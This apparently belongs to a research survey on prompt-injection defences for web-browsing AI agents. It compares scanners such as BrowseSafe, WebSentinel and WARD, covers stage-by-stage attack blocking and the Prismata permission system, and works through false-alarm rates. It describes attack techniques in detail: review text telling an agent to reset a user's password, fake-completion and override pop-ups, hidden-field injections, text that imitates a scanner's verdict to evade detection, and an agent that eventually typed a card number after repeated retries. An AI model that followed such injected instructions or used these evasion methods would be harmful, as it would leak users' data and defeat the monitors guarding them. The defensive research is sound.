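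Identifying which stage stopped an attack is harder when the attack comes from a page than when it comes from a malicious user. Every stage looks safe before the agent reaches the malicious element, so the first safe stage doesn't show what stopped the attack. An agent may also ignore the element in one round and use it in the next. Wu and colleagues therefore credit the stage at which the run last turned from unsafe to safe.

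Each stage's score is the share of attacks it stopped out of those that earlier stages had not. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, of which perception stops 50, planning 20 and execution 3. Perception scores 50%, planning 40% (20 of the remaining 50) and execution 10% (3 of the remaining 30). For prompt injection and deceptive design together, the scores were:

| Harness | Perception | Planning | Execution | Type of executor |
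|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 78.99% | 10.65% | 0% | Rule-based |
| Browser Use, text only | 18.93% | 44.32% | 0% | Rule-based |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 9.96% | 47.22% | 0% | Rule-based |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 15.38% | 78.17% | 0% | Rule-based |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 11.83% | 51.44% | 4.07% | Model-based |
| SeeAct | 10.23% | 35.02% | 1.63% | Model-based |

Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0, the two safest open-source harnesses, stop attacks in different places. Agent-E extracts the text and elements that seem relevant to the task and leaves out much of the rest, including hidden text. Villa and Tan's Prismata filters by page structure instead. The model that reads Agent-E's extract can also flag an attack. In one run, it warned that a product feedback survey has no need for a card number.

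Skyvern 1.0 lets more through to the planner, whose prompt repeatedly refers it back to the user's goal.

### Keeping the user's words in view

Agent-E's planning score is low partly because its models pass instructions to each other. One model may summarise an injected step, such as downloading a file before continuing, as part of a plan. The next model receives the step with no sign that it came from the web page and treats it as an order. When Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E's planner the user's original words along with the earlier model's output, its planning score rose from 19.35% to 43.59%.

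Removing Skyvern 1.0's instruction to stay with the user's goal lowered its planning score from 70.73% to 54.05%. Removing Agent-E's page filter, so that the model saw every element, lowered its perception score by only 6.24 points, from 56.94% to 50.70%.

These experiments used GPT-4o and a sample of 100 page attacks, so the counts behind the percentages are small. The planner's improvement is consistent with a rise from 6 of 31 attacks stopped to 17 of 39, which chance alone would seldom produce. The filter's effect is consistent with 41 of 72 against 36 of 71, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for showing the planner the user's own words is therefore stronger than the evidence for the filter, despite Agent-E's high perception score in the main test. The planner result may apply to many other agents, because most of the surveyed projects have a model rewrite the user's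 request before planning begins.

An agent can stray from its goal even when the goal is kept in the prompt, as a run of Skyvern 1.0 shows. The task was to complete a job application, and the form asked for a credit card number at the end. Skyvern's own version of the goal warned against providing sensitive information. At first the model judged the card field risky and left it empty.

Skyvern then submitted the form but failed to detect that the submission had gone through, so it started again. Over repeated attempts, the model first described the field as unsafe, then as irrelevant, and finally treated it as necessary. It entered the card number even though the warning had been in the prompt throughout.

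Wu and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern across several agents but do not say how common it is. A model makes a new judgement each time it refuses, so each time an agent retries a form, the refusal has another chance to fail. Ordinary code that blocked card numbers on that site would have produced the same result on every attempt.

### What a zero at the executor means

The rule-based executors stopped none of the page attacks, and the model-based ones stopped less than 5% of those that reached them. The rule-based executors turned the planner's decision into a browser command without examining what it meant, so they would have scored zero against any attack. Their result therefore doesn't show that a check at this point comes too late.

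The executors in SeeAct and Skyvern 2.0 had no explicit safety check either, so any refusal there came from the model's general training. Wu and colleagues ran every harness in its recommended default configuration, so the test probably did not measure the effect of optional restrictions such as the lists of allowed and blocked domains in Browser Use's *browser settings*. The conference reviewers point out, in the assessment published with the paper, that the comparison between rule-based and model-based executors rests on differences between whole harnesses, and no experiment changed the executor alone.

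When the user was malicious, the same model-based executors stopped about a quarter of the attacks that reached them (26.94% in SeeAct and 23.51% in Skyvern 2.0). An abusive message looks harmful as the agent types it, but a click on a download button looks ordinary until someone compares it with the task. The results suggest that this comparison was missing. Wu and colleagues recommend checks at execution only as a fallback, for the same reason.

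*When Bots Take the Bait* tested SUPERVISOR, a module between the planner and the executor that makes this comparison. SUPERVISOR uses the user's task to determine which kinds of operation the agent may perform and how sensitive the data it enters may be. A model then classifies each proposed click or entry, and SUPERVISOR blocks any that exceed these limits. It also checks for contradictions between the page and facts the user has supplied, such as an employer's real email address.

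SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by 78.1% on average, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Some failures came from vague tasks. If the user said only to complete a form, SUPERVISOR could allow a malicious field for private information because the user had asked the agent to fill in the form. The study does not establish how well the module would withstand adaptive attackers.

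Cheong and colleagues placed their check even later, just before the agent submits a form. A separate model compares the form's contents with a summary the user provided for the task, and clears optional fields whose contents don't come from that summary. Their over-disclosure score, which combines how many kinds of unneeded information the agent submits and how sensitive they are, fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Task success stayed at 65.0%.

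The check never clears required fields, since that could make the task fail. The site's form therefore determines which fields are exempt, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in a required field, where they stayed. A check at submission also cannot undo the agent's earlier search through private records. Still, the check shows that software can stop an unwanted disclosure at the last moment when it has something from the user to compare the disclosure with.

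Both of these checks depend on a model's judgement, but a few others don't need a model. Browser Use lets a developer restrict a stored password to particular host names, so the agent can't have it typed into a form elsewhere. This works because someone has named the right destination in advance. The rule does not limit where the agent may navigate, and once the password is on the page, the page and some agents can read it. A payment card is harder to restrict, because the user may want to buy something from a shop that nobody listed.

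## BrowseSafe and other scanners that look for injected text

A scanner is a separate classifier that checks page content for prompt injections, regardless of what the agent does next. It can flag an injection before the agent's model proposes an action, whereas SUPERVISOR and the form check work only after it has proposed one. Perplexity published a scanner in November 2025, and *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes how it works and how it was trained and tested.

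### How BrowseSafe screens a page

Developers mark every agent tool that can return text written by outsiders, such as tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. BrowseSafe classifies the result each time the agent uses one of these tools. It reads the raw content and ignores any summary a model has added, because an injection may already have affected the summary. It receives HTML text but not images or the user's task, so it can judge only whether a page contains an injection.

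The classifier is a version of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled pages. It runs while the agent's own model plans the next step, so much of the scanning time adds no delay. BrowseSafe splits long pages into chunks, classifies them in parallel, and blocks the whole page if it flags any chunk. The agent then receives a notice explaining what happened, so that it can change course and tell the user. The notice leaves out the injected text because that text might still mislead the agent, or might help the attacker improve the attack if the agent repeated it in a reply.

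The classifier gives each page a score, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alarm. For pages near that threshold, the team proposes a further check by a slower reasoning model, because such models handled unfamiliar variations better. Attacks found this way can become new training data. If the second model clears the page, the system can still check the agent's later tool calls more strictly, because some doubt remains. The study does not measure how much either step helps.

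### The benchmark and its results

BrowseSafe's benchmark has 14,719 pages, including 3,680 for testing. To make them realistic, the team studied 100,000 anonymised results from a browser agent with millions of users. They put text from real websites into generated HTML and added 11 types of injection. The simplest are direct commands to ignore earlier instructions. Others claim false authority, pose as hypothetical questions or use a language other than English.

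Some injections are in places that a browser does not display, such as code comments and hidden form fields. Others are in visible passages, which a language model rewrote so that the injection matched the page's subject and style. Both attacked and clean pages contain distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden security tokens. Without distractors in the clean pages, a classifier could learn to treat any hidden text as an attack.

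BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacked test pages, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged did contain attacks. Its developers set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of clean pages, though the published scores work out to about 1.7% on the test set. Classification took less than a second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the general-purpose models, caught about 80% when it reasoned first, but took 23 to 36 seconds and refused to classify more than 600 of the pages. GPT-5 caught about 79% and took about two seconds. Meta's small PromptGuard 2 classifier caught only 22%.

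BrowseSafe was trained on pages made the same way as the test pages, which gave it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the other models would do as well or better with the same training.

### What detectors rely on

The team compared how hard attacks were to detect by averaging the balanced accuracy of more than 20 detectors. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of attacked pages caught and the share of clean pages passed, so guessing scores 50%. Among attack types, injections in other languages were the hardest to detect, at 76.0%, and attempts to extract the agent's system instructions were the easiest, at 85.0%. Detectors also did better on explicit commands, at 84.9%, than on injections that read like normal page text, at 74.6%.

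Detectors did best on injections in hidden parts of the page and worst on rewritten visible text. Scores were lowest for injections in page footers and table cells, but only a few samples used those locations. Accuracy was 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors depend too much on trigger phrases, English wording and superficial page structure.

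BrowseSafe was weakest at detecting injections in positions missing from its training data. The team retrained it several times, each time withholding one kind of example, and measured the result by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was 0.905 with ordinary training, 0.863 on withheld attack types, and 0.788 on withheld placements. It did not drop on new websites. An attacker may therefore gain more from putting an injection in an unusual place than from inventing a new type of attack.

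### Attacks that contain no instruction

Some attacks contain no explicit instruction for a detector to find. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six text detectors and six image detectors on material from six published attacks. The text set had 991 attack passages and 2,707 harmless ones. Two people read the attack passages and marked 601 as containing an explicit instruction.

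Detectors missed nearly all of the other 390. The best one caught 17 of 204 image captions without an instruction, and none caught any of the 186 passages of web text without one. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught over 90% of web text with explicit instructions in two of the attacks. When the team rewrote malicious forum comments to remove the explicit instruction but keep the aim, its detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The main results give 61% for the original comments.)

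The text detectors could miss even explicit instructions. Together they caught 1.4% of 216 misleading pop-ups, in which other text surrounded the instructions. GPT-4o caught 75% of the same pop-ups from screenshots.

The detectors look for wording that is out of place on a normal page, so they have nothing to find in a request that resembles ordinary site business. A shop's page might ask for a phone number so that the courier can call, and a thief's page could use the same sentence. The agent can tell only from its task whether to supply the number, as with the card field on WebTrap Farm's course form.

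### Judging a passage in context

Some attacks that look harmless in isolation look odd beside the rest of the page. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) uses this in a two-step scanner. The first step extracts eight kinds of passage that might carry an attack, such as forms, pop-ups, comments and emails. It finds most of them by code patterns and uses GPT-4o for pop-ups.

In the second step, GPT-4o compares each passage with a shortened version of the page. It checks whether the passage duplicates an existing element or its purpose, pressures the reader, or asks for sensitive data. A second login form would raise suspicion even if its wording were normal.

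The test used 3,698 attacked pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages. WebSentinel classified 99.1% of the pages correctly, compared with 87.1% for PromptArmor and 71.9% for BrowseSafe. Context greatly improved detection of one attack, EIA, which adds forms and fields that collect personal data. WebSentinel missed 1.2% of those pages with the page as context and 49.7% without it. Removing the context also raised false alarms on one set of clean pages from 1.3% to 54.8%.

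The eight kinds of passage match the places where the five test attacks put their content, so the test provides little evidence of how well WebSentinel detects attacks elsewhere on a page. WebSentinel also has no access to the user's task, so it can flag a form that does not belong on the page, but not a normal form that is irrelevant to the task.

### Scanners that receive the task

*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, April 2026) takes the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers trained it on about 5,400 pages generated by GPT-5, half of them with unrelated instructions inserted at random. They first taught it with worked examples of reasoning, then rewarded correct verdicts. If it flags a page, the browser asks the user whether the agent may continue.

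The larger version caught 98.4% of attacks on similar generated pages, with no false alarms. On separate collections, it caught 93.7% of attacks in EIA and 87.6% in VPI, which consists of misleading pop-ups, emails and messages. A verdict took 3.2 seconds, but the tested agents needed more than five seconds to choose an action, so running the two in parallel added no delay. Reasoning did not always help. In two failures the team examined, the scanner identified the injection at first but later overlooked it and concluded the page was clean.

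*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), from an overlapping team, takes the same three inputs but uses far more varied training data. Its roughly 177,000 examples come from 709 web addresses and 10 imitations of platforms such as email and social media. The team also inserted harmless pop-ups, messages and banners into clean pages, so that a pop-up alone would not indicate an attack.

The next training stage used injections aimed at the scanner itself, which is also a model reading the attacker's text. In the last stage, another model generated new attacks, and WARD trained on those it had missed. The study also tested the earlier scanners, and the table shows the share of attacks each caught.

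| Test set | BrowseSafe | WebAgentGuard, 8B | WARD, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's own test pages | 19.4% | 85.2% | 99.7% |
| Misleading pop-ups | 0% | 76.1% | 100% |
| EIA: added forms and fields | 94.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
| VPI: pop-ups, emails and messages | 0% | 78.1% | 100% |
| WASP: forum posts and GitLab issues | 66.7% | 58.3% | 100% |

These BrowseSafe figures are almost the reverse of those in WebSentinel's test, where Wang and colleagues found that the scanner caught about 26% of EIA pages and 90% of VPI pages. The two studies may have prepared the HTML differently before passing it to the classifier. Whatever the cause, a scanner's accuracy on one study's pages is a poor guide to its accuracy inside a particular harness.

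The effect of attacking the scanner itself also depends on the type of attack. In WebAgentGuard's own tests, a plain command addressed to the scanner did not hurt detection much and sometimes improved it. Cao and colleagues instead used text that imitated a scanner's verdict. In the HTML of their own test pages, this text reduced the larger WebAgentGuard model's detection rate from 85.2% to 22.9%, while WARD still caught every attack.

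Because these scanners are given the user's task, they could in principle recognise a normal-looking request that the user has no reason to fulfil. But both teams trained their scanners to label pages as attacked or clean, not to decide whether an action fits the task. In their published ablations, the teams removed training stages one at a time but did not remove the task, so it is unclear how much the scanners use it.

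### False alarms when attacks are rare

About half of the pages in BrowseSafe's benchmark contain an injection. On the web the share is far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Let *p* be the share of pages with an injection, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean pages that it flags. The share of alarms that are false is then

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

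Assume that BrowseSafe keeps its benchmark performance in use, with *r* at 84% and *f* at 1.7%. For every million pages, the results would be:

| Pages with an injection | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 420,000 | 8,500 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,400 | 16,830 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 840 | 16,983 | 95% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 7 | 17,000 | 99.96% |

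The last row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, which is probably too low for web agents. But even if one page in a hundred contained an injection, most alarms would be false.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads 30 clean pages and the errors are independent, a 1.7% false alarm rate gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems with less disruptive interventions could accept a rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. At 5%, the chance would be 79%. False alarms also accumulate within a page when a scanner judges each passage separately. Liu and colleagues calculate that a rate of 2.5% per comment becomes 15.5% per page, at about seven comments a page.

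*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, collected about 603,000 pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier had flagged over a year, plus several hundred thousand that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models voted on whether each page tried to redirect an agent, and confirmed 58,036. Even if all the confirmed pages had come from the flagged group, roughly nine in ten flagged pages would have been false alarms by this standard.

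The benchmark built from these pages pairs each attacked page with a copy that lacks only the injection. On the clean copies, GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms 14% to 15% of the time, depending on the page format, and GPT-5.5 did so 19% to 21% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 5% but missed more attacks. All of them used the original BrowseSafe prompt, so another prompt might give a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

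The team also trained a much smaller text detector on the pairs. Its false alarm rate was 1.35% on HTML, but 5.8% on accessibility trees and 7.4% on Markdown. Scanning 1,000 pages cost about 18 cents, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

A separate scanner can help even when an agent's model is good at recognising injections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it had flagged the same injection when run as a detector. The agents had instructions to finish the job without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them more likely to follow injections.

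WARD's false alarm rate was much lower, at about 0.25% of steps on WebArena, a set of test websites that the team assumed to be free of injections. WARD reduced task completion by less than 0.4%. The larger WebAgentGuard flagged 12% to 14% of the same kind of steps and reduced completion by 8% to 11%. At WARD's rate, a 30-page task would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm. WebArena has only a handful of sites, so WARD's rate on the wider web could be higher.

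### Attackers who adapt

A scanner faces a harder test when the attacker can retry. Cao and colleagues tested WARD with the same attack generator used to train it, but on new websites and with up to ten tries per page. Attacks got past the larger version on 3.1% of pages and the smaller one on 5.6%, down from 21.9% and 28.8% before the last training stage. An attack counted as successful if another model judged it valid and WARD missed it, whether or not an agent acted on it.

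A second test used an outside attack framework with a different model as the attacker. WARD again held the attack success rate to about 3%, compared with 92% for PromptArmor. These attacks targeted tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, which didn't involve browsers or screenshots.

*AdaptiveVPI*, published in November 2026, reports an average attack success rate above 91% against the defences it tested. That figure averages over several defences, so it cannot be compared directly with the rate for one scanner. Results also depend on the source of the attacks. WARD's first test used a generator it had been trained against, and its second used an unfamiliar attacker but no web pages. Neither test shows how WARD would perform against an unfamiliar attacker who adapts attacks on web pages.

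Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested their small detector on web pages with a working agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Injections collected from real sites succeeded on 4.0% of tasks without the detector and 1.4% with it. After eight adaptive attempts, the rates were 78.9% without the detector and 60.4% with it. After up to 64 attempts, they were 93.6% and 84.2%, so the detector delayed adaptive attacks more than it prevented them. It also blocked 6.9% of clean pages and reduced the completion of harmless tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%.

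The detector lowered the success rate of attacks that had to change something, such as by sending a message, from 82.1% to 66.7%. In 182 of the 194 such attacks that still succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed anything wrong.

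## Prismata: working out permissions from page structure

Prismata, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley published in July 2026, works out which controls on a page the user's task needs and disables the others. Unlike a scanner, it does not try to recognise attacks, so an injection may still lead the agent's model to try to reset a password, but the reset button will be disabled.

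Villa and Tan apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Their system runs inside the harness, between the browser and the agent's model, and needs no changes to websites. It derives the permissions from the DOM and the task, so it tests how much software can infer about a user's wishes from page structure when it is also given the task.

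### The web entanglement problem

Many agents work without a browser and call tools instead, such as a function that sends an email given a recipient, a subject and a text. Software can check such a call before it runs, because the function's name and arguments show what it will do. Defences such as CaMeL, which fixes its plan of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data, depend on this.

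A web agent's command to click element 101 doesn't show what the click will do. A check has to read the page to find out, and the text that misleads the agent may also mislead the check. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.

Permissions for whole sites, such as Chrome's limits by origin, are too coarse to stop prompt injection, because a site's reviews and account settings share an origin. Deleting everything that strangers wrote would remove the attack, but often also the information the user asked for, such as reviews when the user wants the best-reviewed bow tie. Developers could mark the untrusted regions of their pages, but Prismata is meant for the many sites where they haven't.

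### From the root of the page to a button

In the paper's example, a shopper named Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie. Eve has posted a review of the bow tie containing instructions for the agent to reset Alice's password. The DOM is a tree, so a single chain of elements leads from its root to each control. The chain to the account settings might run through the page's header and a navigation menu to a button marked "Account settings", while Eve's review is on a different branch.

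Prismata's action gate relies on this separation. It lists every control on the page (buttons, links and form fields), and a language model evaluates each one separately. The model's input is only the task, the control's text and the chain of elements that contain it. Ordering a bow tie doesn't require the account settings, so the gate disables the account settings button. Eve can't change that decision by rewording her review, because the review isn't part of the model's input.

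The gate gives up some accuracy for this protection. If a sentence beside a "Buy now" button explains that clicking it charges the stored card at once, the gate does not receive that sentence. Villa and Tan acknowledge that a model with more context might label elements better, but they deliberately chose the narrower view. The gate also works when nobody has attacked the page. In principle, it could disable "Buy now" for a user who only wanted to add a kettle to the basket, though the study did not test for mistakes of that kind.

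A second component uses a model to label each page element by its source, which may be the developer, another user, a marketplace seller or an outside party. It starts at the root of the page and moves down. At each level, Prismata shows the model the element and everything above it, but nothing below or beside it, and fixes the label before revealing the next level. The model can infer from a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card" that strangers' text will follow. Prismata then applies the label for that source to the whole branch, and the model reads no further into it.

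If the task does not need the reviews, Prismata removes their branch from what the agent sees. If it does, the reviews stay visible, but the agent can't click or fill in anything among them. A separate policy model, which is given only the task, not the page, can rule out whole categories of content beforehand. Cancelling a subscription, for example, should not require reviews, marketplace listings or advertisements.

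Ordinary code enforces the result. It deletes the branches marked for removal from the accessibility tree that the agent reads, and removes the identifiers of read-only elements. When the agent asks to click something, the code looks up the element's permission and rejects a forbidden click before it reaches the browser. Prismata repeats all this at every step, so it also processes content that appears later. Unlike the rule-based executors in WebTrap Farm, this code can check a click against a table of permissions that models prepared based on the task.

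### Biba's model and the lower of two permissions

The top-down labelling borrows from Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) set out for the US Air Force. Military computer security had dealt mainly with who could read secrets, whereas Biba's concern was who could corrupt information. In the model, every program *s* and every file *o* has an integrity level, written *il*. Under the strict version of the policy:

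- *s* may read *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≥ *il*(*s*)
- *s* may change *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*)

Together, the rules stop low-grade information from reaching a high-grade program or file, even through a series of intermediaries. A more lenient version lets a program read anything but then lowers its level to min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*)), so the level never rises. Similarly, no element in Prismata can have more trust than the element that contains it, and the labelling model does not read untrusted text before deciding how far to trust it.

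According to MITRE's report, the guarantee holds only to the extent that someone has assigned the levels properly. In the report, levels were meant to reflect a person's trustworthiness and the damage that sabotage could do to national security. In Prismata, a language model infers them from headings and class names. The rule that trust cannot rise also has no effect until something has lowered the trust level. The outer layers of a page belong to the developer, so if the model mistakes a box of reviews for the developer's own work, the reviews can keep the developer's level of trust.

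The action gate is a second line of defence against such errors. For each element *e*, Prismata computes

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), labelling(*e*))

so the stricter of the two decisions applies. An attacker who wants to unlock a control has to get a permissive answer from both. Whether the attacker can influence them depends on where the injected text is.

| Position of the injected text | Which decision it cannot influence |
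|---|---|
| Not on the chain from the root to the control | The action gate's |
| On the chain, below a structural cue such as a "Reviews" heading | The top-down labelling's |
| On the chain, with no cue above it | Neither is safe |

Eve's review and the account settings are an example of the first row. Villa and Tan's example of the second is a button for direct messages. The chain to that button runs through a profile section that contains a display name that a user chose. The class name "user-profile" comes before the display name, so Prismata restricts the button before the labelling model reads the display name.

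A decision can be wrong even if the attacker cannot influence it. For example, the gate's model could decide that a bow tie order might need the account settings, and the argument does not rule this out. In the third row, however, the damage is local because the injected text can affect only the controls beneath it in the tree. A product listing there could not unlock the account settings elsewhere on the page.

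### How often no cue precedes the attacker's text

The security argument depends on the third position being rare. To measure this, the team took one page from each of 2,832 popular sites in the Common Crawl archive and another 2,832 pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. They then counted the places on these pages where someone other than the developer had supplied content.

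| Untrusted content | Paths | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All untrusted paths | 90,408 | 100% |
| With a control somewhere below the untrusted content | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Also with no structural cue before the control | 94 | 0.10% |
| After setting aside ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

Most text written by strangers sits at the end of a branch, with no control below it. Where there was a control, a cue usually came first, but in 94 cases none did. Of those, 79 were ordinary links, which Villa and Tan set aside, reasoning that following a link on a well-built site only fetches a page and changes nothing. The other 15 were buttons, form fields and other elements that respond to clicks.

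Whether to leave out the links depends on the attack. The paper defines the problem as misuse of an honest site's features, which excludes links to other sites. But its main tests use pop-ups meant to send the agent to a malicious site, and they count a click as a success for the attacker. For such attacks, 94 is the more relevant number.

Even the 0.10% figure describes only where ordinary people's text happens to be, not the chance that an attack will work. An attacker chooses where to write and can use the same weak spot every time. The share of sites with at least one weak spot anywhere would be a better guide to the risk. The 94 cases lie on at most 94 pages, or 1.7% of the sample, but the sample includes only one page from each Common Crawl site, and a site that looks safe on that page may have a weak spot on another. The low figure does mean that an attacker on a typical site may have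 nowhere suitable to write, which matters when the attacker wants to reach that particular site's users.

Mind2Web supplied 65,416 of the 90,408 paths in the sample. Its pages come from successive steps of the same tasks and often have much the same layout, so the sample contains far fewer than 90,408 independent observations.

Language models did the counting. One marked the content that did not come from the developer, and another checked for the cue. The team adjusted the first model's instructions after checking pages by hand, but the paper gives no error rate for either model. Small errors could change the result considerably. If the second model was wrong in 5% of the 992 cases where it reported a cue, the 94 would become about 144. That model also had access to the whole path, whereas Prismata has to recognise the cue before it has access to what follows. The count also leaves out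 any strangers' text that the first model mislabelled as the developer's.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) separately tested how well a model can find untrusted content from a page's structure. They replaced all the text on pages from Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab with a note of its length, so that no injection could influence the model's labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to find the untrusted regions using the tags, class names and layout, a short description of the page, and examples of what counts as untrusted.

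Measured against hand-made labels, the model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. It also marked some trusted groups as untrusted, and these made up about a fifth of the groups it marked on GitLab. Most class names on Booking.com are meaningless strings of characters, which give a model less information.

These miss rates are far above 0.10%, but they measure how often a model fails to recognise untrusted content when no attacker can interfere. The 0.10% is instead the share of cases in which an attacker could interfere with both of Prismata's decisions. Prismata's labelling model may do better than a model that sees no text, because it sees headings and other text on the way down. Still, mistakes it makes without an attacker's interference are probably a more common weakness than the rare positions that the paper counts.

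### Results against pop-ups

The main tests used pop-ups based on an attack in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). That paper found that agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and that telling agents to ignore them did not help. Villa and Tan adapted the attack to the WebArena test sites, which run real software such as GitLab. One pop-up offered a shortcut, another claimed that the task was complete, and a third tried to override the agent's instructions. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini, and the table shows averages over three runs.

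| Condition | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Task success, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut pop-up | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| Fake completion pop-up | 92.5% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Override pop-up | 100.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |

Prismata almost eliminated successful prompt injections against an agent that was easily fooled without it. In harmless runs, it lowered the completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. The agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks even without Prismata, so the effect on a more capable agent, which would use more of each page, is uncertain.

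Prismata removed the pop-up or made it read-only in 93.1% of cases on average, and in 88.4% for the shortcut pop-up. Some of the protection in the table came from the agent, which did not click on every pop-up that got through. The attack success rates are therefore lower than the share of pop-ups that Prismata missed.

Pop-ups also test only part of the design. They are strangers' content designed to be clicked, so removing strangers' content is enough to defeat them. In the example of Alice and Eve, the agent misuses a button that the developer put there. If the task requires the agent to read reviews, only the action gate can prevent that misuse. There is much less evidence on this kind of attack.

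### Results on WASP and against adaptive attackers

WASP is a security benchmark that plants injections on GitLab and a forum. Some injections try to misuse the site's own features, for example to change the user's account email address. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, WASP has 21 attack templates, which testers combine with two harmless user tasks and two ways of wording the injection.

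Villa and Tan used one of the wordings, which gives 42 attacks. One succeeded without Prismata and none succeeded with it. Because there was only one success to prevent, the result is almost no evidence of how well Prismata works. Zero successes in 42 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is higher than the 2.4% observed without any defence.

The benchmark has become too easy for many current models. Nikolić and colleagues found that the original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. After they strengthened the attacks, 17% worked on an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reports that ordinary agents working through the browser still began to follow the injection in up to half of the forum attacks, depending on the model, but never achieved the attacker's full goal. Testing Prismata with the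 models that follow injections most often would be more informative.

For the adaptive test, the team aimed the three pop-up attacks at Prismata itself and ran them on 20 WebArena tasks. Without the defence, the shortcut succeeded 100% of the time, the fake completion 65% and the override 85%. With it, none succeeded. Zero successes in 20 tasks is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 14% for each attack, or about 5% for the three combined.

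These results are encouraging, but the paper does not report how many rounds the attackers had, and 20 tasks cover only a few kinds of page. The attacks were again pop-ups, so they did not test whether an attacker could find one of the rare positions with no cue before it.

### Agreement with an expert

To check the top-down labels, a security expert labelled 20 page states by hand, four from each of five WebArena sites, spending about an hour on each state. The team then compared which elements stayed available to the agent under the expert's labels and under those of each of six models.

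The expert also allowed more than 93% of the elements that each model allowed. GPT-5.4 nano did best on this measure, at 98.7%, but it withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert allowed. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance between the two kinds of error.

At an average of 98.7%, a page with 200 permitted elements would have two or three that the expert would have blocked, and an attacker may need only one. Villa and Tan acknowledge this, and add that other parts of the system may limit the damage. The pages in the comparison had no injections. The expert replaced only the top-down labels, so the study does not show how often the action gate's decisions about what a task requires would match a person's.

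Nikolić and colleagues tested how a single wrong label affects their defence, which hides untrusted text from the agent. They marked GitLab's issue descriptions, where the injections were, as trusted. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, compared with 17% with no defence. These figures are rough because there were only 12 attacks, but they suggest that one wrong label can remove much of a structural defence's advantage and leave the user dependent on the model's resistance to injection.

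### Cost and delay

Judging every control separately takes many requests to a model. In matched runs of 20 tasks, the agent's requests took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata. With it, the agent and the three labelling components together took about 4,130 seconds, or two and a half times as long. The action gate was the slowest of the three components. Some requests run at the same time, so the user's wait may be shorter than the total.

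Model costs for the same 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62. They would have been about $4.55 without caching, which reuses earlier labels and parts of earlier requests. Caching works well because sites repeat layouts across pages, so a user who visits many unfamiliar sites would benefit less.

### What the design leaves out

Prismata trusts the people who run the site. It protects against injections that outsiders post on a legitimate site, but would treat an injection by the site's developer as the most trusted text on the page. It is not designed for sites that attackers own, such as the scam sites Zscaler found.

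The system also covers only text, so an agent that works from screenshots could still read an injection in an image. Villa and Tan suggest that the same permissions could apply to regions of a screenshot.

Third, Prismata assumes that the agent can use only a fixed list of commands, none of which runs code. The test harness enforces this limit, and Prismata can then check a click because the command names an element. In newer harnesses such as Browser Use 1.0, models write programs, and a table of permissions for elements would not be enough to control those programs.

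Prismata's most important limitation concerns harmful actions that fall within the task, such as buying a worse product because of fake reviews. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into the description field of a product page, but the review contains an instruction to put the text in the title field instead. Both fields are in the form the agent has to edit, so field-level permissions may well allow it to write to either. As *Secure-CUA* points out, Prismata leaves untrusted text visible to the agent when the task needs it, and that text can still influence which permitted action the agent chooses.

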